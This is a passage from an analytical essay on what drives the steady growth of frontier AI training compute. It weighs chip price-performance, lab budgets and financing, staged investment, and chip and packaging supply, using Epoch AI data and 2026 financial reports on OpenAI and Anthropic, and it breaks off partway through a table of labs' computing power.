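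But this agreement is a weak test. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for compute growth, so any growth in performance per dollar between 1.14× and 1.71× would have been consistent with it. The periods also differ, with the compute trend starting in 2020 and the performance trend in 2023. And chips themselves made up only 44% of the average training cost in Cottier and colleagues' data, with most of the rest going to other server parts and networking.

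The step from 2.4× to 3.5× isn't evidence that spending accelerated, either. In its table of individual models, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2 million and Grok 4 cost $500 million, in 2023 dollars. Between the two, cost grew 2.9× a year, while operations per dollar grew 1.4× a year, from 1.6×10¹⁷ to 1.0×10¹⁸. A few early entries in the table probably make cost appear to grow more slowly than it did. For example, AlphaGo Zero is listed at $600,000, three times the cost of Google's GNMT, with a tenth of the compute. That cost presumably still includes the simulated games, which Epoch AI no longer counts in AlphaGo Zero's compute.

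### What makes chips better value

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, lists three main sources of recent improvement: smaller transistors, better chip designs and less precise arithmetic. Smaller transistors, the switches that make up a chip's circuits, let a manufacturer fit more arithmetic units into the same area.

Design gains come largely from specialized circuits. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the most important of these, the Tensor Core, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. An ordinary core performs one multiplication and one addition per tick of the chip's clock. In one tick, each of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers and add a third, which takes 64 such pairs of operations. The computation in neural networks is almost entirely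 this kind of multiplication, so they benefit far more than most software.

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the rounding coarser, but the circuits are smaller and the numbers use less memory. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers used to train networks with 32-bit numbers, but have gradually learned to use 16-bit and then partly 8-bit ones. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, so a lab that switches to lower precision can record more training compute on the same chips in the same time.

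Peak speeds listed by Epoch AI show how much the choice of arithmetic matters.

| Nvidia chip | Release | 32-bit, ordinary cores (FLOP/s) | 16-bit, fastest available (FLOP/s) | Second speed ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 9.3×10¹² | 1.9×10¹³ | 2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 1.6×10¹³ | 1.2×10¹⁴ | 8 |
| A100 | 2020 | 1.9×10¹³ | 3.1×10¹⁴ | 16 |
| H100 | 2022 | 6.7×10¹³ | 9.9×10¹⁴ | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | 6.2×10¹³ | 2.2×10¹⁵ | 35 |

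From the P100 to the B200, speed grew by 27% a year in the first of these columns and 82% a year in the second. Any single rate of hardware progress therefore depends on which column is used, or on whether the comparison moves from one to the other. "Huang's law", a claim about the pace of chip progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress.

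The 35% a year that Sevilla quoted to Filan holds precision fixed. The June 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the extra gain from moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit Tensor Cores at a factor of ten. Spread over a decade, that adds 0.10 orders of magnitude a year to the 0.13 from steady improvement. This raises better chips' share of compute growth of 4.2× a year from 21% to about 37%. Epoch AI also found that chip speed in frontier training grew 1.6× a year when it started the analysis in 2017, but 1.4× when it started in 2018, probably because the earlier start captures more of the move to Tensor Cores.

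Gains from smaller number formats can't continue indefinitely. Common formats for AI have already shrunk to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

Better chips cost more, so speed per dollar grows more slowly than speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked the fastest Nvidia data-center chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. Its 16-bit speed grew 69% a year and its launch price grew 23%, so speed per dollar grew about 37% a year. That is close to Epoch AI's older estimates. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning, or grew about 40% a year, and later used 35%, with an interval of 25% to 47%.

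### Why new chips leave no steps in the trend

Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter since 2023 by the inflation-adjusted spending on them. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year on average, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. A lab that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training during this period therefore gained more than 49% a year in FLOP per dollar.

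The improvement was very uneven. Until mid-2024 it was only 6% a year, because buyers spent most of their money on the H100 and its close relative the H200, at nearly constant prices. Nvidia's Blackwell generation then brought the GB200, with about 1.8 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300, with about 2.3 times. As buyers shifted their spending to these chips, average performance per dollar roughly doubled each year.

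The swings in performance per dollar, a flat period followed by a surge, are too small to show up in training compute. Averaging Epoch AI's figures for each quarter, weighted by spending, shows that performance per dollar never strayed more than about 30% from a steady 49% line. On a trend of 5× a year, 30% equals two months of growth. If a lab replaced every H100 with a GB300 overnight at equal cost, it would gain about six months. The typical frontier model is already a year ahead of or behind the trend line, so the Blackwell step would not be visible in the scatter.

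Labs also replace their chips gradually. In Pilz and colleagues' data, the A100 became the most common chip by 2023, three years after its release, and the H100 passed half of total performance only in mid-2024. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Frontier models released in the same year can therefore be trained on different chip generations, which spreads each hardware improvement over several years.

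Developers also have spare capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest company-owned clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A lab with such a cluster can make its next run several times bigger by using more of the cluster, without adding new chips. Grok 4 set its record in July 2025 on Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 H100s and H200s, when most new spending already went to Blackwell chips.

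Better chips explain part of the growth rate but little of its steadiness. With flat budgets and growth of 49% a year, training compute would take about 17 years to grow a thousandfold. At 5× a year, it takes a little over four years.

### What the shares leave out

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave chip performance "a modest role" in AI progress. In the calculations above, better chips account for 21% to 37% of compute growth. Much of that range comes from different choices about what to count as better chips and what to count as more spending.

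The H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as the P100 of 2016 and performed 17 times as much computation per dollar, so it was about 100 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in price equals 39% of the gain in speed. The whole gain counts as faster chips when growth in compute is split into chips, time and speed, but 39% of it counts as spending when growth is split into dollars and performance per dollar. Under the second split, the extra compute from longer runs also counts as spending, because a longer run uses up more of the hardware's value.

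Performance per dollar reflects pricing as well as engineering. Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025, but Google gets its chips at roughly production cost, while Nvidia's customers pay a large markup. If Nvidia cut its prices by a third, its chips' performance per dollar would rise 50% with no change in the chips themselves.

The shares also can't show what would have happened without one of the factors. Suppose chips had stayed at their 2018 speed. Labs might have bought more of the slow chips and reached the same run sizes, in which case faster chips saved money but added nothing to compute growth. Or labs might have judged large models too expensive and cut their budgets, in which case growth would have dropped by more than the 27% that the first split assigns to speed. The recorded figures are consistent with both possibilities,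 so finding the causes of growth requires evidence about how developers decide what to buy and how long to train.

### Whether the parts offset one another

A bad year for one factor can coincide with a good year for another, but with only three factors this does little to steady the growth of compute. Suppose three independent factors each add an average of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Variances of independent quantities add, so the total grows by an average of 0.6 a year with a standard deviation of √3 × 0.2, or 0.35. The standard deviation falls from 100% of average growth to 58%, but it rises in absolute terms, so compute would tend to stray further from its trend line than any of the three factors would from theirs.

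For the total to be steadier than this, the factors must offset one another, so that one tends to be high when another is low. If each pair of the three factors has correlation r and each factor has standard deviation s, the variance of the total is

3s² × (1 + 2r)

With r at –1/3, the total varies only as much as a single factor, and at –1/2 it doesn't vary at all. A lab could produce such correlations by first deciding how much compute a run will use, then training for longer if it has fewer chips. Epoch AI has similarly suggested that if training runs stop getting longer, developers could make up for it with more chips.

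There is little evidence that this has happened so far. One indirect test uses the percentile ranges in the first table of this section. A trend's slope is harder to estimate when the points scatter widely, so the width of each range roughly indicates the scatter. In orders of magnitude, the ranges are 0.105 wide for the number of chips, 0.096 for training time and 0.037 for speed. If the factors were independent, the range for their product should be about 0.147 wide. The actual width is 0.139, which suggests little offsetting. However, the product's trend is estimated from fewer models, which widens its range and could hide a mild effect.

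In the clusters studied by Pilz and colleagues, by contrast, chip numbers and speed per chip seem to be negatively correlated. If the two were independent, their 90% intervals (1.5–1.8× for chip numbers and 1.5–1.7× for speed per chip) would imply an interval for total performance about 0.096 wide in log10 units. The actual interval, 2.4–2.7×, is only about half as wide. The team selected clusters by total performance, so a cluster of slow chips could reach the top 10 only if it had a great many of them, while one with fast chips could get in with fewer. This selection produces a negative correlation even if no owner deliberately used more chips to make up for slower ones.

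If spending and chip price-performance offset each other, compute should lie closer to its trend than cost does. Cottier and colleagues report an R² of 0.58 for their cost trend. If the models are spread evenly over the period, that implies costs typically differ from the trend by roughly a factor of 5, about the same as for the compute of top-10 models. This similarity weakens the case for offsetting. Errors in the cost estimates account for some of the scatter, so true spending may have been steadier than the estimates, which would weaken the case further.

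The best single example comes from industry-wide chip sales. In Epoch AI's table, quarterly spending rose sevenfold between early 2023 and mid-2024, while performance per dollar barely changed. Over the next year and a half, spending only a little more than doubled, while performance per dollar rose 2.4-fold. Growth in the computing power sold each quarter still slowed from about 5× a year to about 3×, so the two changes only partly canceled. There is also no sign that buyers spent more to make up for the lack of better chips. ChatGPT had just set off a rush for computing power, and the H100 was the chip Nvidia was selling.

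## Testing whether budget growth explains the trend

Higher spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the recent growth in training compute. This is the main reason growth has been fast, but it doesn't explain why growth has been steady. Budgets could steady growth if scarce money stops developers from jumping far ahead of the trend, or if dependable funding lets them avoid falling far behind it. Either effect would have to have lasted since 2012, even though the money has come from very different sources over that time.

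### Where the money came from

Until about 2019, developers paid for their largest training runs out of research budgets. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations. Elon Musk, its biggest early backer, later testified that he had given it roughly $38 million, partly as rent for its offices (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in the same lawsuit that its computing costs in 2017 were roughly $30 million (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026).

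These sums were small, but the runs were far cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that Google's record-setting GNMT run of 2016 cost about $200,000. OpenAI's computing budget for 2017 would have covered 150 such runs, and Google could have afforded many more. Yet the record for training compute rose by only a third in the three years after GNMT. Lack of money probably didn't limit the size of the largest runs in those years, so it is a poor explanation for the pause.

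Investors and cloud companies then paid much of the cost. Microsoft, which also supplied OpenAI's computers, invested $13 billion in the company between 2019 and 2023, according to a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Customers still contributed little. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2022 revenue at $28 million. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million.

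Since 2023, revenue and debt have become major sources of funding, though investors still cover large losses. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, as Stan reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The funding periods overlap. Google and Meta have paid for AI out of their other businesses throughout, and xAI still had annual revenue below $1 billion after training Grok 4.

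Training compute grew at a similar pace under these different arrangements. The record rose 4.1× a year from AlexNet in 2012 to September 2019, 9.2× a year from then to GPT-4 in March 2023, and 3.9× a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The middle figure is high mainly because that period began at the end of the pause after GNMT. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, growth was 4.5× a year. Grok 4 cost about 2,500 times as much as GNMT, and hardly any of the lenders and customers who pay for AI today were involved in 2016. Factors that apply only to recent years, such as lenders' willingness to finance chips, therefore can't explain the whole trend.

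### Two companies' spending

Brockman also testified that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. That is about 1,700 times the 2017 figure, or growth of 2.3× a year. Both figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, including answering users' requests.

An average growth rate calculated from two endpoints doesn't show whether growth was steady. Epoch AI put OpenAI's compute spending at around $6 billion a year in mid-2024, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports of $16 billion for 2025. Spending therefore grew by an average of 2.1× a year up to 2024 and by about 2.7× the year after, and it will grow 3.1× in 2026 if the plan holds. This growth rate is rising, whereas the training compute of frontier models has, if anything, grown more slowly since 2018 than before.

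The growth rates don't quite match either. Operations per dollar have grown 1.4× to 1.75× a year, depending on the estimate. With spending growing 2.3× a year, compute would grow 3.2× to 4.0× a year, somewhat slower than the largest runs have grown. A developer can close such a gap by devoting more of its computers to one run.

Anthropic's records are more detailed because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) repeats Reuters' figures for 2025, which come from a draft of the prospectus, and Sacra's *Anthropic* gives figures for the first nine months of 2026.

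| Period | Compute and infrastructure | Growth on a year earlier | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – | – | – |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion | 5.6× | about $0.4 billion | – |
| 2025 | $7.3 billion | 3.0× | $4.6 billion | 12× |
| First nine months of 2026 | $18.8 billion | 4.3× | $33.2 billion | 13× |

Quarterly spending was much less even. Subtracting the half-year figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) from longer totals gives about $2.0 billion for the third quarter of 2025, then $2.9 billion, $3.4 billion, $5.6 billion and $9.9 billion over the next four quarters. Depending on the quarter, the growth rate would have multiplied spending by between 1.7 and 10 if it had continued for a year.

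Even so, Anthropic's budget stays within about a third of a line drawn from its first point to its last, which rises 4.2× a year. At that rate, a gap of a third equals less than three months of growth. A typical frontier model is about a year ahead of or behind its trend, so Anthropic's budget has been steadier than the frontier's training runs. But the comparison makes the budget look steadier than it is, because the series covers only three years and the line is drawn through its endpoints, which limits how far the other points can be from it.

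Anthropic's funding was far less steady than its spending. It raised $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May 2026. A company can hold such sums in reserve and spend them gradually. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for nearly four years of compute spending at that quarter's rate.

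Long contracts also make sudden cuts difficult. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. For about 80% of this, it either couldn't cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. By November the total had reached $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. Anthropic had spent about $21.8 billion on compute in the previous 12 months, so the contracts alone imply spending growth of roughly 3.2×, although payments due and recorded expenses aren't quite the same.

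Reserves and contracts thus plausibly explain why spending at a large lab is steady today. They do little to explain how fast spending grows, since a company can sign contracts for any amount, and they don't explain the years when a record-setting training run cost less than a house.

### The loop from revenue to compute

Better models attract more paying customers. The revenue pays for more compute and attracts investors who fund still more, and developers use that compute to train better models. If each round of this loop increased compute by the same proportion, compute would grow at a constant percentage rate without anyone planning it.

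OpenAI and Anthropic provide the best test because they earn most of the revenue in frontier AI. You and Bye put the two companies' combined annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew 3.1× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5× in the first part of 2026.

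Anthropic and OpenAI have counted sales through cloud partners differently. If a customer paid $100 to use an Anthropic model on Amazon's cloud, Anthropic recorded $100 of revenue and treated Amazon's share as a cost. Until 2026, OpenAI recorded only $20 from a comparable sale through a partner, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

The combined totals therefore mix two measures, which makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than it would if both were measured the same way. Anthropic's growth has also slowed since the summer. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, a growth rate of about 2.3× per year.

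Compute hasn't followed these swings closely. Epoch AI reports that the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity roughly tripled each year, while the two companies' combined revenue growth rose from 3.1× to 4.7×.

Anthropic's accounts show why the two can come apart. Let m be the revenue a company earns for each dollar it spends on compute, and let s be the amount it spends on compute the next year for each dollar of this year's revenue. Compute spending then grows by a factor of

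s × m

each year. A steady loop would require this product to stay constant, most simply because both numbers do.

| Growth in Anthropic's compute spending | m | s | s × m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 0.16 | 19 | 3.0 |
| First nine months of 2025 to the same months of 2026 | 0.58 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Year to September 2026 to payments due the following year | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose tenfold, and the following year's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell by almost as much. Investors funded most of the compute when revenue was small and a smaller share as it grew. This pattern would make sense if Anthropic, its investors and its suppliers decided how much compute to add and then found the money wherever they could. It doesn't fit a loop in which revenue determines how fast compute spending grows, because in 2025 revenue grew 12-fold and compute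 spending only threefold.

Revenue may still affect the timing of compute spending. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026, and its compute spending grew 78% in the third, when revenue growth slowed to 47%. A company rushing to buy capacity for a sudden increase in customers would probably show this pattern, but one episode is only weak evidence that spending follows revenue with a delay. The purchases also may not lead to a larger training run, because serving customers takes compute too.

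The early history is harder to explain this way. Training compute grew 5.8× a year from AlexNet to GPT-3, when revenue was negligible, and more slowly after ChatGPT brought in billions of dollars. Customers' payments therefore did not sustain the earlier growth, although the expectation of future customers may have helped persuade investors.

### Why investors proceed in stages

Scaling laws predict how far a larger run will reduce a model's error, but not how much customers will pay for the improvement. Epoch AI argues that this uncertainty leads investors to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each step before paying for the next.

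A decision tree with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company that now spends $1 billion on compute is considering an increase to $1 trillion. It could spend the $1 trillion at once, or spend $10 billion, then $100 billion, then $1 trillion, and stop as soon as a step fails. Each step has a 70% chance of success, and the project earns $2.5 trillion if all three succeed and nothing otherwise. The possible outcomes are as follows, in billions of dollars.

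| Outcome | Probability | Result with three 10× steps | Result with one 1,000× step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling fails at 10× | 30% | –10 | –1,000 |
| Works at 10×, fails at 100× | 21% | –110 | –1,000 |
| Works at 100×, fails at 1,000× | 14.7% | –1,110 | –1,000 |
| Works at every scale | 34.3% | +1,390 | +1,500 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | +288 | –143 |

The three-step plan costs $110 billion more if everything works, but it turns an average loss into an average gain because half the time the company learns that it should stop before it has spent the trillion. This advantage depends on how uncertain the steps are. If each step had a 95% chance of success, the single leap would be slightly better, with an average gain of $1,143 billion against $1,136 billion, and it would deliver the result years sooner.

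GATE, an economic model of AI automation, illustrates how much investment can appear optimal when uncertainty plays little part. According to Epoch AI, which calls the result dubious, the optimal investment in the model is $25 trillion right away. The model also takes little explicit account of how long construction takes. Six large technology firms were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate they would take 25 years to spend $25 trillion.

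In early 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. That was over a thousand times what OpenAI spent on compute that year, almost exactly the size of the single leap in the example. Investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Since then, the industry has moved toward such sums in stages. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost around $600 billion and raised the estimate to $856 billion in July, as Stan reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The July figure and Anthropic's commitments together come to about a quarter of Altman's $7 trillion, spread over many years.

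Staging helps explain why developers don't get far ahead of the trend when the next step is expensive, but it explains less about the slope. A tenfold step every 17 months is growth of 5× a year, while the same step every three years is 2.2×, and staging gives no reason to expect one rate over the other. The interval depends partly on how long it takes to build a data center, train a model and see whether it sells.

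The argument also explains little about the years when runs were cheap. A run a thousand times the size of GNMT would have cost about $200 million, which Google could have lost without serious harm. OpenAI increased compute about a hundredfold between GPT generations when that meant going from a $2 million run to a $40 million one. Even recently, xAI was willing to gamble nearly $10 billion on hardware for the second phase of Colossus, when its revenue was below $1 billion a year.

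### Whether money is the binding limit

A limit is binding if relaxing it would change the outcome. If finance were the binding limit on compute, a developer could find chips and buildings but not the money to pay for them. Anthropic's recent expansion is a useful test because much of the borrowing behind it came before the company's revenue surged.

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualized revenue was then less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion that lenders have since committed to the project, about $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips and $15.2 billion for five data centers.

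A company created for this one transaction, rather than Anthropic, borrows the money from investors led by Apollo, an investment firm. It buys the computers and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments help repay the debt. If they stop, the lenders can recover money from the computers. Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, has promised to cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses.

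| Share of the chip debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid early | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2, repaid early | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The last row is the most informative. Investors lent $4.5 billion at 8.5% interest, with no protection except Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the computers. At that rate, the $24 billion in the row above would have cost another $660 million a year. That is less than 2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute by the third quarter of 2026, so the higher interest alone wouldn't have stopped the project. But lenders might not have supplied so much without Broadcom's promise.

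The data centers use a similar arrangement. Developers borrow to construct the buildings, a company called Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The five sites will supply 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. Lenders to one site receive 7.75% interest despite Google's support, which suggests they still see real risks, including construction delays.

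The lenders are also proceeding in stages, releasing the chip money in about 16 installments as the computers arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. The installments limit their losses if the project goes wrong and tie spending to the pace of deliveries. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, and notes that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in similar deals through 2028.

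A serious objection is that this is one project at a company whose revenue then grew faster than almost anyone expected, and that the largest loans depended on suppliers with a stake in the sale. Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited amounts. Forlini (2026) warned in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that future computing costs could exceed Anthropic's ability to pay. The commitments she described have since grown by more than half, to about six times the money the company has available. Under its July plan, OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it takes in.

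The cloud companies behind the labs are also under strain. In *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, Klein (2026) calculates that quarterly capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX has risen sevenfold since late 2022 and tripled since the start of 2025. It grew about 1.5× a year before 2025 and has grown about 2× a year since. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure at five large cloud companies would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep expanding. Investors have also become warier. EconoTimes noted that shares in three smaller AI cloud companies (CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN) fell more than 30% in October.

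The sums also become implausible within a few years. The leading labs' compute can grow faster than the industry's only while they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that once their share stops rising, growth of 4× a year would require total spending on AI infrastructure to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Even doubling each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, more than Altman sought in 2024. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

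These objections are mostly about the coming years, and they give good reason to expect the slope to fall. They don't show that money limited growth in the past or limits it now. In November 2026, Anthropic still planned to raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees by selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

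Anthropic's third-quarter accounts suggest a shortage of computers rather than money. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to compute bought on short contracts, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company said this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multiyear deals. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute that quarter, according to the headline of Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). That was about half of its compute bill. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available and was paying a premium to get computers sooner. Epoch AI had already reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip was up about 30% in 2026. Part of the recent growth in budgets has therefore gone into higher prices for the same computers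 rather than more training compute.

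## Testing whether chip supply and construction times set the pace

Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for computers it could use immediately suggests that chips and data centers are now scarcer than money. A physical limit could explain steady growth better than budgets can, because factories and power lines expand slowly no matter who pays for them. But supply can explain the whole trend since 2012 only if it limited the largest training runs throughout that period and those runs grew at about the rate it allowed.

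### From chip design to working computer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these chips. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, so it uses a separate manufacturing chain, which supplied about 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC etches circuits onto silicon wafers, which yield logic dies, the pieces that do the arithmetic. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

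Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the dies with data. TSMC then joins dies and memory into a single unit, a step called advanced packaging. The finished chips go into servers, which go into a data center with a large power connection. One chip draws about 1,000 watts, so a data center with a million chips needs at least a gigawatt.

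Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. Another six weeks to six months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. The whole process therefore takes roughly five to ten months, even without a queue.

Packaging and memory were the slowest stages of chip production in 2025, so they limited how fast output could grow. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Chip designers that need more logic dies can outbid phone makers for them. In packaging there were almost no other buyers to outbid, so output could grow only as fast as TSMC added capacity. A Micron executive said in December 2025 that memory had the "most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

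The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges put packaging capacity at 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025, so average capacity was about 2.1 times as high in 2025 as in 2024. Newly installed computing power grew 2.7×, so each packaged wafer must have provided about 1.3 times as much computing power.

### How a queue smooths demand

A queue at the slowest stage can turn erratic orders into steady deliveries. In a hypothetical example, a factory can deliver 100 units in the first quarter and expands its capacity by 25% each quarter, while its customers order in bursts.

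| Quarter | New orders | Deliveries (at full capacity) | Orders still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 125 | 75 |
| 3 | 250 | 156 | 169 |
| 4 | 50 | 195 | 24 |
| 5 | 400 | 244 | 180 |
| 6 | 150 | 305 | 25 |

Orders range from 50 to 400 units, yet deliveries grow by 25% every quarter, or 2.4× a year, because some customers are always waiting. Once the queue empties, deliveries depend on demand again. If nobody had ordered in the sixth quarter, the factory would have delivered only 180 units, fewer than in the fifth.

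Also, even if a queue for chips makes total deliveries rise smoothly, one developer's purchases can still jump, because a customer who pays more or signs earlier can get a much larger share.

### The surge of 2023

Customers weren't always waiting for AI chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia sold 226,000 A100s in the second quarter of 2022, but only 152,000 A100s, H100s and close variants in the first quarter of 2023. The switch to the H100 may account for part of the drop, but a company with a long queue of buyers would be unlikely to sell a third fewer chips.

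The rush after ChatGPT's release changed that. The table shows the total computing power of the Nvidia and Google chips sold each quarter, in H100-equivalents (the capacity of one H100).

| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 91,000 | – |
| Q1 2023 | 117,000 | 1.3× |
| Q2 2023 | 245,000 | 2.1× |
| Q3 2023 | 394,000 | 1.6× |
| Q4 2023 | 534,000 | 1.4× |
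| Q1 2024 | 693,000 | 1.3× |
| Q2 2024 | 824,000 | 1.2× |
| Q3 2024 | 1,015,000 | 1.2× |

Quarterly sales, measured in computing power, grew about sixfold during 2023. More chips and better chips contributed about equally. Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because the H100 had replaced the A100. Growth then slowed and steadied, averaging 2.5× a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter, much like deliveries from the factory in the example.

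If chip supply determined the size of the largest training run, that size should have jumped soon afterward. The record rose only 2.4-fold from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini Ultra in December, then went unbroken for 14 months. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from mid-2024, took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP each, less than Gemini Ultra. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025, almost two years after the quarter with the fastest growth in sales.

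Training compute might still have followed chip sales with a delay. From late 2022 to the third quarter of 2024, quarterly sales of computing power grew 11-fold. Training runs were also getting about 1.4 times longer each year, so together the two trends should have made the largest run grow about 20-fold. Grok 3 took 17 to 22 times as much compute as GPT-4, depending on the estimate. The match is close, but it depends on a single model, and a different choice of dates would have changed the result.

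A delay can't explain the years before the surge. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019. It puts growth across all major chip designers since 2022 at 3.3× a year. The two figures cover different sets of chips, but they suggest that growth in chip supply sped up considerably. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs didn't speed up, averaging 4.5× a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.9× from GPT-4 to Grok 4.

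The largest runs also used too small a share of the chip supply for a shortage to have stopped them. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on an estimated 25,000 A100s, and Nvidia sold more than 700,000 A100s that year. xAI opened its Colossus cluster in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, equal to about 8% of the H100s and H200s sold in the first half of that year. A developer willing to pay could have assembled a much larger cluster without waiting for TSMC to expand. Chip supply therefore can't have been the only thing controlling the size of runs, and it probably mattered little before 2023.

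### How the labs outgrew supply

Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3×. Longer training runs explain much of the difference. Multiplying 3.3× annual growth in chips by 1.4× annual growth in training time gives 4.6×, so the largest run's share of the world's computing power needed to rise only about 8% a year. If the stock had instead grown 2.3× a year, the figure for Nvidia's chips since 2019, that share would have had to rise more than 50% a year.

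More direct evidence comes from the labs' total computing power, which they use for experiments and answering users' requests as well as training. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's total grew 3.7× in 2024, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000, and 4.5× in 2025, to 1.74 million. Anthropic's grew 5.7× in 2025, from an estimated 209,000 to 1.19 million. The world's stock of AI computing power only tripled that year, so both companies increased their share.

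The table gives the estimates for five leading labs at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that chips equal to 16 million H100s were running worldwide.

| Lab | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
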